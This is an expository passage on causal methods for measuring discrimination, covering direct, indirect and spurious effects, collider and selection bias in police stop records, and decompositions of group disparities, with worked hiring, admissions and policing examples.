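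*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) argues that the natural indirect effect depends on the level chosen as the reference, so the direct path is not really disabled. In the Berkeley admissions data, this choice changes either effect by 7 percentage points. In a thought experiment that Pearl proposed for this case, quoted by Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), all the women keep their preferred departments but give their sex as male on the application form. Their admission rate would have stayed at 30.3%, which suggests no direct effect. If the men had given their sex as female, their rate would have risen by 7 percentage points. An analyst who reports only one of these results should say whether it assumes the women's or the men's choices of department.

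Bhadane and colleagues point out that treatment can be unequal even when the direct effect is zero, because opposite biases in different departments may cancel. This happens in the women's column, where the advantage in department A offsets the small disadvantages in C and E. The department-by-department table is more informative here than any average.

### Path coefficients and path-specific effects

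These complications vanish in linear models, where the effect of one variable on another is the same whatever values the rest take. Each arrow then has a single coefficient, and a path contributes the product of the coefficients along it. In the hiring example the coefficient on A → M is 0.5, because belief raises the chance of a referral from 0.2 to 0.7. The coefficient on M → Y is 0.1 and the one on A → Y is −0.15. Substituting the equation for referrals into the equation for hiring gives

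−0.15 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.10.

With either baseline, the natural direct effect is −0.15 and the natural indirect effect is 0.05, which add up to the total effect of −0.10. The controlled direct effect is also −0.15, with or without a referral.

With more than one intermediate variable, "indirect" covers several paths, and we may be interested in only some of them. Suppose the records also show whether an applicant has done an internship, L. A referral raises the probability of an internship by 0.2, belief lowers it by 0.1 because the internships involve work on holy days, and an internship raises the probability of being hired by 0.3. The coefficient on M → Y then shrinks to 0.04 and the one on A → Y to −0.12, because part of each old coefficient was an effect through internships.

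| Path | Product of coefficients | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| A → M → Y | 0.5 × 0.04 | +0.02 |
| A → L → Y | −0.1 × 0.3 | −0.03 |
| A → M → L → Y | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 | +0.03 |

The total effect is still −0.10, but the direct effect has shrunk from −0.15 to −0.12 only because we recorded another variable. The direct effect depends on which variables the graph includes. If we could record every step of the employer's deliberations, the direct effect of A on Y might be very small.

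A path-specific effect is the effect of A on Y along a chosen set of causal paths. It compares the outcome when A is set to 1 along those paths and 0 along all others with the outcome when A is 0 along every path. Chiappa and Isaac analyze a graph of this shape and choose the direct arrow and every path through M. In the example, those paths contribute −0.12 + 0.02 + 0.03 = −0.07, and the path that passes only through internships contributes the other −0.03.

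Outside linear models, we cannot always isolate the effect along whichever paths we choose. Isolating A → M → Y from A → M → L → Y would require an applicant's referral status to take its value under belief when the employer looks at it, and its value under non-belief when it influences the internship. We generally cannot determine what would happen in that case, even with data on all four variables. Chiappa and Isaac's set of paths avoids this problem because it does not separate the paths through M.

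### Omitting a common cause and including an intermediate variable

An analyst who wants the effect of belief on hiring has to decide what to adjust for, and can go wrong by leaving something out or by putting too much in. With the same hiring records, the estimated difference between believers and non-believers is as follows:

| Adjusted for | Difference in hiring rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.308 |
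| Education | −0.10 |
| Education and referrals | −0.15 |
| Referrals only | −0.358 |

Leaving out education causes omitted-variable bias whether or not the regression includes referrals. Including referrals is a mistake only if we want the total effect. If we want the employer's direct response to belief, the correct estimate is −0.15, not −0.10. So we have to say which paths we want to measure before we can decide which variables belong in the regression.

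In 2018, Jung and co-authors called omitted-variable bias the norm in discrimination studies. They call the opposite error, adjusting for too much, included-variable bias. They ask how much of a disparity the decision-maker's legitimate aims can justify, which is a somewhat different question from the causal effect of race, but the danger of over-adjusting is similar.

In 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011, officers frisked 44% of the white people, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were therefore about 1.7 times as high for the minority groups as for white people. Adjusting for everything on record before the frisk, including the place, the suspected crime and the officer's stated reasons for the stop, reduced that ratio to about 1.2. Frisks are meant to find weapons, but some of these factors may have little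 to do with whether a person is carrying one. If officers frisk more readily in certain places for no good reason, and more Black people are stopped there, adjusting for place hides the resulting disparity.

Jung and co-authors instead estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon, using the stops that led to a frisk, and compared frisk rates among people with the same estimated risk. They tested the method on artificial data in which officers ignored race but responded to circumstances that predicted risk poorly. Among people of equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. A regression on all the recorded circumstances showed hardly any difference, while adjusting for estimated risk alone reproduced both figures almost exactly.

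The regression on everything correctly measured the direct effect of race, which was zero in the artificial data, but it failed to measure unjustified disparity. Adjusting for risk corrects that error, but officers see things that nobody writes down, and omitting such a variable can still make the estimates of risk wrong.

### Unmeasured causes of department choice and admission

The case for a fair admissions process at Berkeley compares men and women within departments. It needs an assumption that the total effect does not, namely that nothing unmeasured affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection in an exchange with Bickel, published in 1977, using state of residence as an example. Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another possibility. Call the unmeasured factor U. The graph then contains the path

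A → M ← U → Y.

Department, M, is a collider on it, so comparing men and women in the same department opens the path.

An invented engineering department shows how much this could matter. Half of the men and half of the women in the applicant pool are well prepared. Men apply to engineering whether or not they are well prepared, but women expect a cool reception and apply only if they are well prepared. The department admits 60% of well-prepared men and 20% of other men. It lowers every woman's chance of admission by 20 percentage points, so it admits 40% of well-prepared women.

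Half the male applicants are well prepared, so the department admits (60 + 20)/2 = 40% of the men. All the female applicants are well prepared, and it admits 40% of them too. The admission rates are equal even though the department penalises every woman who applies. The Pennsylvania page assumes that men and women applying to Berkeley were equally well qualified overall. That assumption also holds in this example, but it does not make the department's admission rates a fair comparison, because men and women can be equally qualified across the whole pool and still differ among the applicants to a given department.

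U has no arrow into sex, so the overall gap in admissions still measures the total effect of sex. But splitting that gap into direct and indirect parts becomes unreliable.

Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley data can establish once such a factor is allowed. If sex has no direct effect on admission, every department m must satisfy

Σ_y max_a P(M=m, Y=y|A=a) ≤ 1.

For each department, the test adds two numbers. The first is the share of all men who applied to the department and were admitted, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second is the larger of the corresponding shares for those who applied and were rejected. A sum above 1 would prove a direct effect, given the other assumptions of the graph. For department C the sum is 0.11 + 0.21 = 0.32, the highest of the six. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none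 gave a sum above 1. They conclude that the fairness of the decisions can't be determined from these data, because models with and without a direct effect both fit.

That verdict is less informative about Berkeley than it may sound, because the condition would have held even if a department had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The sum for a department cannot exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. That total is 0.44 in department C (0.12 for men and 0.32 for women) and smaller in the other five. The limits on the direct effect are correspondingly loose. By Bhadane and colleagues' formula, the controlled direct effect of being a woman in department A could be anything from −0.84 to +0.80.

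The product formula for a missing common cause helps to judge which parts of that range are far-fetched. Within a department, an unmeasured factor shifts the comparison by its effect on admission times the difference in how common it is among male and female applicants. In the invented engineering department that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly enough to hide the penalty. Explaining away women's 20-point lead in department A would take the same combination, which is unlikely, though perhaps not impossible when 108 women and 825 men applied. In departments C to F the sexes differ by at most 4 points. A factor that raised the chance of admission by 20 points and was 20 points more common in one sex would shift the comparison by 4 points, so near-equality in those departments is weak evidence that their committees ignored sex.

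A record of applicants' preparation could narrow the range by allowing comparisons among similar applicants to the same department. An experiment could do so without that record because, as Pearl notes, randomising both the attribute and the intermediate variable is enough to estimate a controlled direct effect. For admissions, researchers would send fictitious applications to randomly chosen departments and randomly assign the sex stated on each application.

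## How selection into the data distorts a group difference

In an experiment with fictitious applications, the researchers decide who enters the data, but ordinary records usually cover only people who passed some filter. Police files cover people officers stopped, personnel files those an employer hired, and intensive-care records those doctors admitted. If the attribute and another cause of the outcome both affect who passes, the filter is a collider. Restricting the data to people who passed can then create an association between the attribute and that other cause, even when nothing affects the attribute.

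### Stops and encounters

Suppose police officers have 1,000 encounters with minority civilians and 1,000 with majority civilians, where an encounter is any occasion on which an officer sees a civilian. In each group, 100 encounters involve a serious offence, and officers stop everyone in those. In the other 900 encounters in each group, they stop 30% of minority civilians and 10% of majority civilians. Officers use force in 20% of the stops involving a serious offence and 2% of the other stops, regardless of race.

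| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Other stops | 270 | 90 |
| Expected uses of force | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| Force per stop | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Force per encounter | 2.54% | 2.18% |

Belonging to the minority raises the risk of force in an encounter. Officers make 180 additional stops of minority civilians and use force in 2% of them, which adds 3.6 uses of force. But among recorded stops, the rate of force is 4.6 percentage points lower for minority civilians, so an analyst who had only those records might conclude that officers were harsher towards the majority.

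Let A be race (1 for the minority), M a stop, Y the use of force and U the seriousness of the encounter. Besides the causal path A → M → Y, the graph contains

A → M ← U → Y,

which is also the path that threatened the comparison within Berkeley's departments. The stop is a collider on it. Race and seriousness are unrelated across all 2,000 encounters, but 27% of the minority's stops are serious, compared with 53% of the majority's. The product formula for a missing common cause gives (0.20 − 0.02) × (0.270 − 0.526) = −0.046, which is the whole gap per stop.

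How far a filter distorts the comparison depends on ratios. In each group, the odds that a stop is serious are

(odds that an encounter is serious) × P(M=1|A=a, U=1) / P(M=1|A=a, U=0).

Before the filter, the odds that an encounter is serious are 1 to 9 in both groups. The filter multiplies these odds by 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 for the minority and by 1/0.1 = 10 for the majority. If race changed the chance of a stop by the same proportion for serious and other encounters, the multipliers would be equal and the filter would not create this difference.

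The same mechanism has a much weaker effect in the hiring example. Suppose that half of the highly educated applicants in each group interview well, in the version where the employer lowers a believer's chances by 0.1. The employer hires 90% of the non-believers who interview well and 50% of those who don't, which averages to the 70% used before. For believers, the rates are 80% and 40%. Among the people hired, 67% of believers and 64% of non-believers interviewed well. If interviewing well also predicts promotion, a study of the staff alone could find a slight advantage for believers, even though the employer disfavoured them in hiring.

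Recording how serious each encounter was would solve part of the problem. The rate of force is 20% for both groups among serious stops and 2% for both among the others, so the adjusted difference is zero. This correctly describes how officers treat people after stopping them, but it leaves out the 3.6 additional uses of force, which come from stops that would not have happened to majority civilians. The stop is an intermediate variable as well as a collider, and the records include only people who were stopped (M = 1).

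### Correcting the New York records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, raised this problem for research that estimates racial bias from police files. They make four assumptions:

1. Officers use force only after a stop that they record.
2. They never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass.
3. Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority person.
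4. Among encounters with the same recorded circumstances, the civilian's race is as good as random.

Under these assumptions, if race affects any stops, the difference in force per stop understates the effect of race, except in unusual cases, such as when police never use force against white civilians.

To correct the difference, we need to know the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. Knox and colleagues call this share ρ. If a white person had been in the minority civilian's place in each stop, officers would have made only a share 1 − ρ of those stops, and would have used force in them at the rate recorded for white civilians. In the remaining share ρ there would have been no stop and no force. The effect of race on force among stopped minority civilians is therefore

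P(Y=1|A=1, M=1) − (1 − ρ) · P(Y=1|A=0, M=1).

In the police example, 180 of the 370 minority stops depended on race, so ρ is 0.486. The formula gives 6.86% − 0.514 × 11.47% = 0.97%, or 3.6 uses of force in 370 stops. This is the right answer, but we could not have calculated ρ from the stop records.

Knox and colleagues applied their method to about five million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed earlier. They took plausible values of ρ, the share of stops of Black civilians that would not have happened to white civilians, from two other studies. One compared stops with earlier arrest rates and implied a ρ of 32%. The other found that stops of Black civilians produced evidence of the suspected crime less often than similar stops of white civilians, which implied a ρ of at least 34%.

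Under the assumption that stops were not discriminatory, about 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have occurred if those civilians had been white. Correcting for discrimination in stops raised this share to 39%. It also raised the estimated effect on handcuffing for Black civilians from 3.9 additional cases per 1,000 stops to at least 15.5. In their *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox and colleagues reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in their table of estimates for Black civilians, which changed the numbers slightly.

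Most of the increase from 10% to 39% comes from the assumed value of ρ. The uncorrected 10% means that the adjusted rate of force per stop for white civilians was about 0.9 times the rate for minority civilians. If a third of minority stops depended on race, the discriminatory share of force is roughly 1 − (2/3 × 0.9) = 40%. If a tenth did, the share is 19%. The correction is therefore only as reliable as the evidence on stops, which comes partly from other police records.

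### Force per encounter

The second assumption also matters for averages over recorded stops. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this assumption fails because officers would stop some civilians only if they were white. Officers would stop the civilian in 10% of encounters whatever the person's race, in another 6% only if the person belonged to the minority, and in another 5% only if the person were white. Minority race also makes force slightly more likely after a stop, so minority civilians face more force per encounter. But they make up only 1% of encounters, so nearly all the recorded stops involve white people, including many whom officers stopped because they were white. As a result, the average effect of minority race on force among the recorded stops is negative.

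Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the ratio of the risks per encounter instead. If every use of force follows a recorded stop and race has no common cause with stops or force, this ratio is

[P(Y=1|A=1, M=1) / P(Y=1|A=0, M=1)] × bias factor,

where

bias factor = [P(A=1|M=1) / P(A=0|M=1)] / [P(A=1) / P(A=0)].

The formula multiplies the naive ratio of force per stop by a bias factor, which is the odds that a stop involves a minority civilian divided by the odds that an encounter does. It does not require an estimate of how often encounters lead to stops, because that rate cancels. It also does not need the second or third of Knox and colleagues' assumptions. In the police example, the naive ratio is 0.60 and the bias factor is (370/190)/(1,000/1,000) = 1.95, so the product is 1.17, the same as 2.54/2.18.

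The bias factor can be large. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which minority civilians make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, so the factor is (0.8/0.2)/(0.25/0.75) = 12. In the New York data, the naive ratio for Black versus white civilians was 1.29. The corrected ratio was 13.6 when they estimated who meets the police from a population survey of the metropolitan area, and 32.3 when they used a national survey about contact with the police. Every version they tried gave a ratio above 10, so the naive estimate may understate the risk ratio by a factor of ten or more.

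The main uncertainty is in the denominator, because no survey counts the people whom officers see. If an analyst uses population shares instead of encounter shares, the formula compares force per Black resident with force per white resident. That ratio also reflects where commanders send patrols and any differences in behaviour. The figures of 13.6 and 32.3 do not adjust for the circumstances of the encounter. If the assumed odds are off by some factor, the estimated ratio is off by the same factor. In the police example, assuming that minority civilians made up a quarter of encounters instead of half would raise the estimated ratio from 1.17 to 3.5.

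Zhao and colleagues also compared New York's precincts individually, using the residents of each as a stand-in for encounters. The correction raised the ratio in all except Central Park, which had 25 recorded residents, and two precincts where Black people made up over 90% of the Black and white residents combined. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, used mobile-phone data to estimate how much time residents of each precinct spend in the others. This changed the estimates considerably, though they still found a large racial bias. Phone data give a better picture of who is on the street than residence data do, but they don't show whom officers notice there.

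All these methods also assume that race is unrelated to other causes of a stop or of force in comparable encounters. This assumption could fail if officers who use force more readily tend to patrol blocks where more minority people live. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, examine this possibility together with selection into stops. They first add back the encounters that went unrecorded because officers let a white person go but would have stopped a minority person. In the police example, this adds 180 majority encounters without force and lowers the majority's rate of force from 11.5% to 5.9%, below the minority's 6.9%. They then ask how unevenly minority encounters would have to be distributed among officers in the same setting before chance and uneven patrols could explain the remaining difference.

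They applied this to New York stops of males aged 17 to 26, comparing stops in the same area, at similar times and in similar circumstances. They assumed that at least 34% of the relevant encounters would lead to a stop only if the civilian belonged to a minority. On that assumption, the difference in force was no longer statistically significant once the odds of meeting a minority civilian could differ by a factor of 1.33 between encounters in the same setting. Using census data to rule out impossible patrol patterns raised this threshold to 1.36 or 1.37. The odds differ by a factor of 1.37 if, for example, one encounter has a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian and another has a 58% chance. In 77% of encounters, the population of the setting was mixed enough to allow differences this large.

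Ordinary patrol habits might produce such a difference, so the evidence for discrimination in force is fragile. This does not make discrimination unlikely. The threshold describes the least favourable case, in which the encounters most likely to involve minority civilians are also the most likely to end in force. Even beyond the threshold, most of the effects compatible with the data were towards more force against minority civilians.

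### Discrimination after the filter

Selection need not prevent a study of later decisions. Gaebler and colleagues argue that much depends on the order of events. A prosecutor learns an arrested person's race only after the arrest, so the prosecutor's perception of race cannot have affected the arrest, though the police officer's perception may have. Restricting the data to arrested people therefore does not hold fixed an effect of the prosecutor's perception, which is the attribute being studied.

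The quantity they estimate is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 1],

where M = 1 means that the police arrested the person, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the charging decisions that the prosecutor would make on seeing one race or the other in the file. It can be estimated if, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide in either case. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability. In their simulated county, the estimates that used the officers' reports stayed accurate even when race raised the chance of arrest by 40 percentage points.

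Gaebler and colleagues disagree with Knox and colleagues less than it may appear. Knox and colleagues consider a quantity with the same formula for police force, but doubt that anyone can estimate it from stop records, because an officer's suspicion can lead to both the stop and the force, and the records do not capture it reliably. A prosecutor, by contrast, works largely from documents, which a researcher may be able to obtain. Gaebler and colleagues accept that force is a harder case. The same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, so it is hard to imagine changing the race the officer perceives between the two decisions.

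Even a perfect estimate of this later effect leaves out discrimination at the filter. In the police example, the later effect is zero, although race leads to 180 additional stops and more force per encounter. A prosecutor could likewise treat all arrested people alike and still charge many who would not have been arrested if they were white. Huang and colleagues reject the later effect as a measure for their study of force because it leaves out the decision to stop someone.

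Gaebler and colleagues reply that every starting point leaves something out. An analysis that begins with a stop ignores how officers came to notice the person, and one that begins when officers notice the person ignores why they were patrolling that neighbourhood. An effect measured from a later starting point is well suited to judging a prosecutor's own decisions, but an analysis of how much race affects a person's risk of a criminal charge has to begin earlier.

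### Speeding records that begin before the stop

A more direct solution is to collect data on people before the police decide whom to stop. Knox and colleagues suggested using highway cameras to record every passing car, or a random sample of them, and linking the number plates to police records. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, using 19,356,683 location readings from 222,838 drivers in Florida for the ride-hailing company Lyft.

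Beckwith reports in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida* that the data run from 2017 to 2020 and that each driver's phone sent its location every ten seconds. The researchers calculated speed from the distance between successive readings, so they did not have to rely on the speed an officer wrote down. They used licence numbers and times to match drivers to the state's records of speeding citations. For each citation, they looked for the reading that had probably prompted it, preferring readings on roads whose speed limit matched the police record, then higher speeds and times closer to the stop.

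Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The comparisons also accounted for location and vehicle characteristics. Because the data include drivers who were not stopped, the estimate combines the decision to stop a driver with the decision to issue a citation. Beckwith writes in a summary that minority drivers were more likely to be cited "during a traffic stop", which would be a different result and would have the original selection problem.

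The absolute differences are small. The largest estimates amount to about one additional citation in 28 years of full-time driving, partly because drivers were not speeding in 85% of the readings. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) notes that the analysis rests on only about 1,400 citations and that Lyft drivers have unusually strong reasons to obey traffic law. The results may therefore not apply to drivers in general. The researchers also had to infer race with a model that combined photographs with other information, using registered voters' self-reported race. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to speeding and citations, they would tend to make the groups look more alike.

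Lyft's drivers are also a selected group. If drivers with many tickets tend to leave the platform, and officers ticket minority drivers more readily, the minority drivers who remain may be more careful than the white drivers who remain. Comparing drivers at the same measured speed removes much of this problem, but the groups may still differ in other behaviour that an officer might notice.

Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that accident or reoffending rates explained the gap, and suggest that animus against minorities caused it. The evidence for a racial difference in enforcement is stronger than the evidence for this motive. Similar accident rates are evidence against the idea that officers were using race to identify dangerous drivers, but officers could have mistakenly believed that minority drivers were more dangerous without being hostile to them.

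### A prediction that opens a blocked path

A collider can also distort results when nobody is missing from the data. In the earlier music degree example, discriminatory examiners mark women down on the first test but not on the final one. Chiappa and Isaac use a linear model of this example to show what happens when someone predicts the final score from the first.

Let A be 1 for women and −1 for men, with equal numbers of each. For this example only, let M be musical aptitude, which has an average of zero and a variance of one in both groups. The first score is X = M − A and the final score is Y = M. The only path between sex and the final score is

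A → X ← M → Y,

and X blocks it, so men and women do equally well on the final test.

A school that wants to predict Y, but has not measured aptitude, might use the first score alone. The best linear prediction multiplies X by the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1. The variance is 2, because aptitude and sex each contribute 1. The prediction is therefore

Ŷ = X/2 = (M − A)/2.

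The school's prediction averages −0.5 for women and +0.5 for men, although their final scores are the same on average. For example, a man and a woman with an aptitude of 1 will both score 1 on the final test. But the man's first score is 2 and the woman's is 0, so the school predicts a final score of 1 for him and 0 for her.

If the school includes sex as an input, the best prediction becomes

Ŷ = X + A = M,

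which is correct for every student. Holding the first score fixed opens the path, so that at any given score women have two units more aptitude than men. The term for sex uses this association to undo the examiners' bias. Chiappa and Isaac present this as a problem for "fairness through unawareness", the view that a prediction is fair as long as it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. Here, leaving out sex carries the discrimination in the first test into the prediction.

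The remedy works only if the final test is unbiased. If the same examiners also marked women down on the final test, so that Y = M − A, the first score would predict the final score perfectly. Adding sex as a predictor would change nothing, and the predictions would reproduce the discrimination in full.

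## Splitting a group difference into direct, indirect and spurious parts

A hiring gap can combine a penalty for believers, an effect of referrals and a difference in education. Economists have long split such gaps with a regression method, the Kitagawa-Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition. It attributes one part of the gap to differences in the groups' average characteristics and the rest to differences in their regression coefficients. According to *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023), this method is not designed to answer causal questions. Mediation analysis is causal, but it splits only the effect of group membership and leaves out the rest of the observed gap. Zhang and Bareinboim derived the causal explanation formula, which splits the whole gap into a direct part, an indirect part and a spurious part that comes from back-door paths.

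### Deriving the formula

The hiring rate among believers is E[Y(1)|A=1], the average outcome under belief among people who believe. The rate among non-believers is E[Y(0)|A=0]. The two expressions differ in both the value of belief and the people whose outcomes are averaged.

To change one thing at a time we need a third rate, E[Y(0)|A=1]. This is the share of actual believers whom the employer would have hired if they had not been believers. Subtracting this rate from the gap and adding it back gives

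gap = (E[Y(1)|A=1] − E[Y(0)|A=1]) + (E[Y(0)|A=1] − E[Y(0)|A=0]).

The first bracket compares the same people with and without belief, so it is the causal part of the gap. The second compares two groups with belief set to 0 for everyone. Any difference between them must come from how they already differed, so this part is spurious. The spurious part is zero if no back-door path is open.

The causal part still combines the employer's response to belief with the effect of referrals. To separate them, we subtract and add a fourth rate, E[Y(0, M(1))|A=1]. This is the rate at which the employer would hire believers if they kept their actual referrals but the employer treated them as non-believers. The causal part then divides into

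- direct: E[Y(1)|A=1] − E[Y(0, M(1))|A=1]
- indirect: E[Y(0, M(1))|A=1] − E[Y(0)|A=1].

These are versions of the natural direct and indirect effects, averaged over believers instead of everyone. Zhang and Bareinboim put a minus sign in front of the direct term because they define it as what believers would gain if the employer stopped responding to belief.

The formula holds however belief, education and referrals combine to affect hiring, because we have only subtracted and added the same quantities. But the third and fourth rates are hard to estimate because they describe situations that never occurred.

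### Estimating the three parts

Zhang and Bareinboim show that, under certain assumptions, ordinary frequencies are enough. In the notation used here, the three parts are

- direct: Σ_{c,m} [P(Y=1|A=1, M=m, C=c) − P(Y=1|A=0, M=m, C=c)] · P(M=m|A=1, C=c) · P(C=c|A=1)
- indirect: Σ_{c,m} P(Y=1|A=0, M=m, C=c) · [P(M=m|A=1, C=c) − P(M=m|A=0, C=c)] · P(C=c|A=1)
- spurious: Σ_{c,m} P(Y=1|A=0, M=m, C=c) · P(M=m|A=0, C=c) · [P(C=c|A=1) − P(C=c|A=0)].

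The square brackets move one factor to the right with each line. They contain the difference in the employer's decisions in the first line, in referrals at a given level of education in the second, and in education in the third. When we add the three lines, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the observed gap.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) calls these assumptions the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the recorded variables into four groups: the attribute (A), the common causes (C), the intermediate variables (M) and the outcome. A must not affect any variable in C. A and C may share unmeasured causes, but no other two of the four groups may. The analyst doesn't have to say how the variables within C or within M affect one another, which makes the model much easier to apply than a full causal graph.

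As with applicants' preparation at Berkeley, an unrecorded cause of both referrals and hiring that has nothing to do with belief makes only the division into direct and indirect unreliable. The spurious part is unaffected because, if we sum its formula over m, referrals drop out and leave

Σ_c P(Y=1|A=0, C=c) · [P(C=c|A=1) − P(C=c|A=0)].

An unrecorded common cause of belief and hiring would do more damage, because the boundary between causal and spurious would then be wrong too.

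### The hiring example with a referral

In the earlier version of the example, congregations helped believers to get referrals. Suppose instead that most referrals come from current employees, few of whom are believers, so that 30% of believers and 50% of non-believers have one. As before, 25% of believers and two thirds of non-believers have high education. The employer's hiring rate is

P(Y=1|A, M, C) = 0.1 + 0.5C + 0.2M − 0.1A.

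The employer then hires 18.5% of believers and 53.3% of non-believers, a gap of −0.348. We can get from one rate to the other by changing one thing at a time:

| Situation | Hiring rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Believers as they are | 0.185 | |
| The employer ignores belief | 0.285 | 0.10 |
| Believers also get referrals as often as non-believers | 0.325 | 0.04 |
| Believers also have the education of non-believers | 0.533 | 0.208 |

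The gap therefore splits into a direct part of −0.10, an indirect part of −0.04 and a spurious part of −0.208. These parts add up to the gap because the model is linear. If education also affected referrals, the spurious part would include the back-door path A ← C → M → Y as well as A ← C → Y.

The indirect part also has a more practical reading, as the amount of a gap that would disappear if someone equalised an intermediate variable. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) took this approach in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*. They studied racial gaps in wages, unemployment, incarceration and health in the United States, and asked how much equalising test scores would reduce them. They adjusted for childhood socioeconomic status as a common cause of test scores and later outcomes, but left its association with race unchanged. In the hiring example,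 the equivalent is to give believers the referral rate of equally educated non-believers, which would shrink the gap from −0.348 to −0.308. Like the earlier calculation that equalised family circumstances, this one does not require changing the attribute itself.

### When the order of the changes matters

Now suppose that the employer trusts referred applicants and penalises belief only in applicants without a referral. The employer hires 21.5% of believers, and the gap is −0.318. The spurious part is still −0.208, so the causal part is −0.11. To divide it, we need believers' hiring rates in four situations:

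| | Referrals as common as among non-believers | Believers' actual referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Employer ignores belief | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| Employer penalises belief | 0.275 | 0.215 |

The causal part is the difference between the top left and the bottom right. If we introduce the penalty first and then reduce the referrals, the direct part is −0.05 and the indirect part is −0.06. If we reduce the referrals first, the indirect part is −0.04 and the direct part is −0.07. The formula above uses the second order, but the first is equally valid.

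The order matters when predicting what a reform would achieve. Removing the penalty while referrals stay as they are would raise believers' hiring rate by 0.07. Equalising referrals while the penalty stays would raise it by 0.06. Doing both would raise it by 0.11, less than the sum, because believers with a referral do not suffer the penalty. Zhang and Bareinboim suggest predicting the effect of closing a path by deleting its term from the formula. In this example, that method correctly predicts a gap of −0.248 after removing the penalty. For equalising referrals, it predicts −0.278, but the actual gap would be −0.258.

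Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, avoids choosing an order by measuring both effects from the same starting point and reporting the remainder as an interaction. Here the starting point is the top left cell, so the direct part is −0.05, the indirect part −0.04 and the interaction −0.02. The interaction arises because belief causes 20 in every 100 believers to miss a referral that would have protected them from a penalty of 0.1.

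To see how common interactions are, Plečko tested for five kinds in each of ten datasets on subjects such as credit, criminal justice and health. Ten of the 50 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and three remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. This suggests the order often makes little difference, but the tests can miss interactions. In one of Plečko's constructed examples, the interaction is +1 in half the population and −1 in the other half, so it averages zero.

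The boundary between the causal and spurious parts can depend on a similar choice. Suppose the employer penalises belief only in highly educated applicants, whether or not they have a referral. The gap is then −0.273. Few believers are highly educated, so the penalty lowers their average outcome by only 0.025. It would lower non-believers' average outcome by 0.067 if they became believers.

| People for whom we measure the effect of belief | Causal part | Spurious part |
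|---|---|---|
| Believers | −0.065 | −0.208 |
| Non-believers | −0.107 | −0.167 |
| All applicants | −0.090 | −0.183 |

The first two rows are the two versions of Zhang and Bareinboim's formula. The third follows Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, who write the gap as the total effect in the population plus a difference of two confounding terms:

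[P(Y=1|A=1) − P(Y=1|do(A=1))] − [P(Y=1|A=0) − P(Y=1|do(A=0))].

If the question is how much belief harmed the believers who applied, the first row gives the answer.

Plečko and Bareinboim also divide the spurious part among several common causes. Suppose that parents' schooling affects an applicant's education, and that both affect belief and hiring. For each group, we first average the hiring rate over the whole population's distribution of parents' schooling, and then over the population's joint distribution of parents' schooling and education. The change in the rate at the first step is the share due to parents' schooling, and the further change at the second is the share due to education. The data determine these shares if there are no unmeasured common causes and the analyst takes causes before their effects.

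### The labels depend on the graph

These calculations assume that education is a common cause and referrals an intermediate variable. If belief instead comes first, and some believers leave school early for religious reasons, then education is an intermediate variable. As in the example of convictions and schooling, reversing this arrow does not change the records.

The whole −0.208 now counts as indirect. The effect of belief on believers grows from −0.14 to −0.348, and nothing is spurious.

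The direct part stays at −0.10. It would also stay unchanged in less convenient examples, because its formula averages over the education and referrals that believers actually have, regardless of how they came to have them. A claim about the employer's own response to belief is therefore less sensitive to this mistake than a claim about the total effect.

The direct part, however, depends on which variables the records contain, as the internship example showed. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives an example where women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points are direct. Those 16 points include employers' treatment of women, but also any effect of being a woman that runs through variables missing from the dataset.

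Researchers sort the same kinds of variables differently. In Zhang and Bareinboim's original hiring example, education is a common cause, while where an applicant lives is an intermediate variable, because believers like to live near religious institutions. Plečko and Bareinboim's 2022 definition of the standard fairness model lists zip code among the common causes and education among the intermediate variables. Their 2023 paper likewise treats redlining, the refusal of loans in certain neighbourhoods, as a source of spurious association between race and lending.

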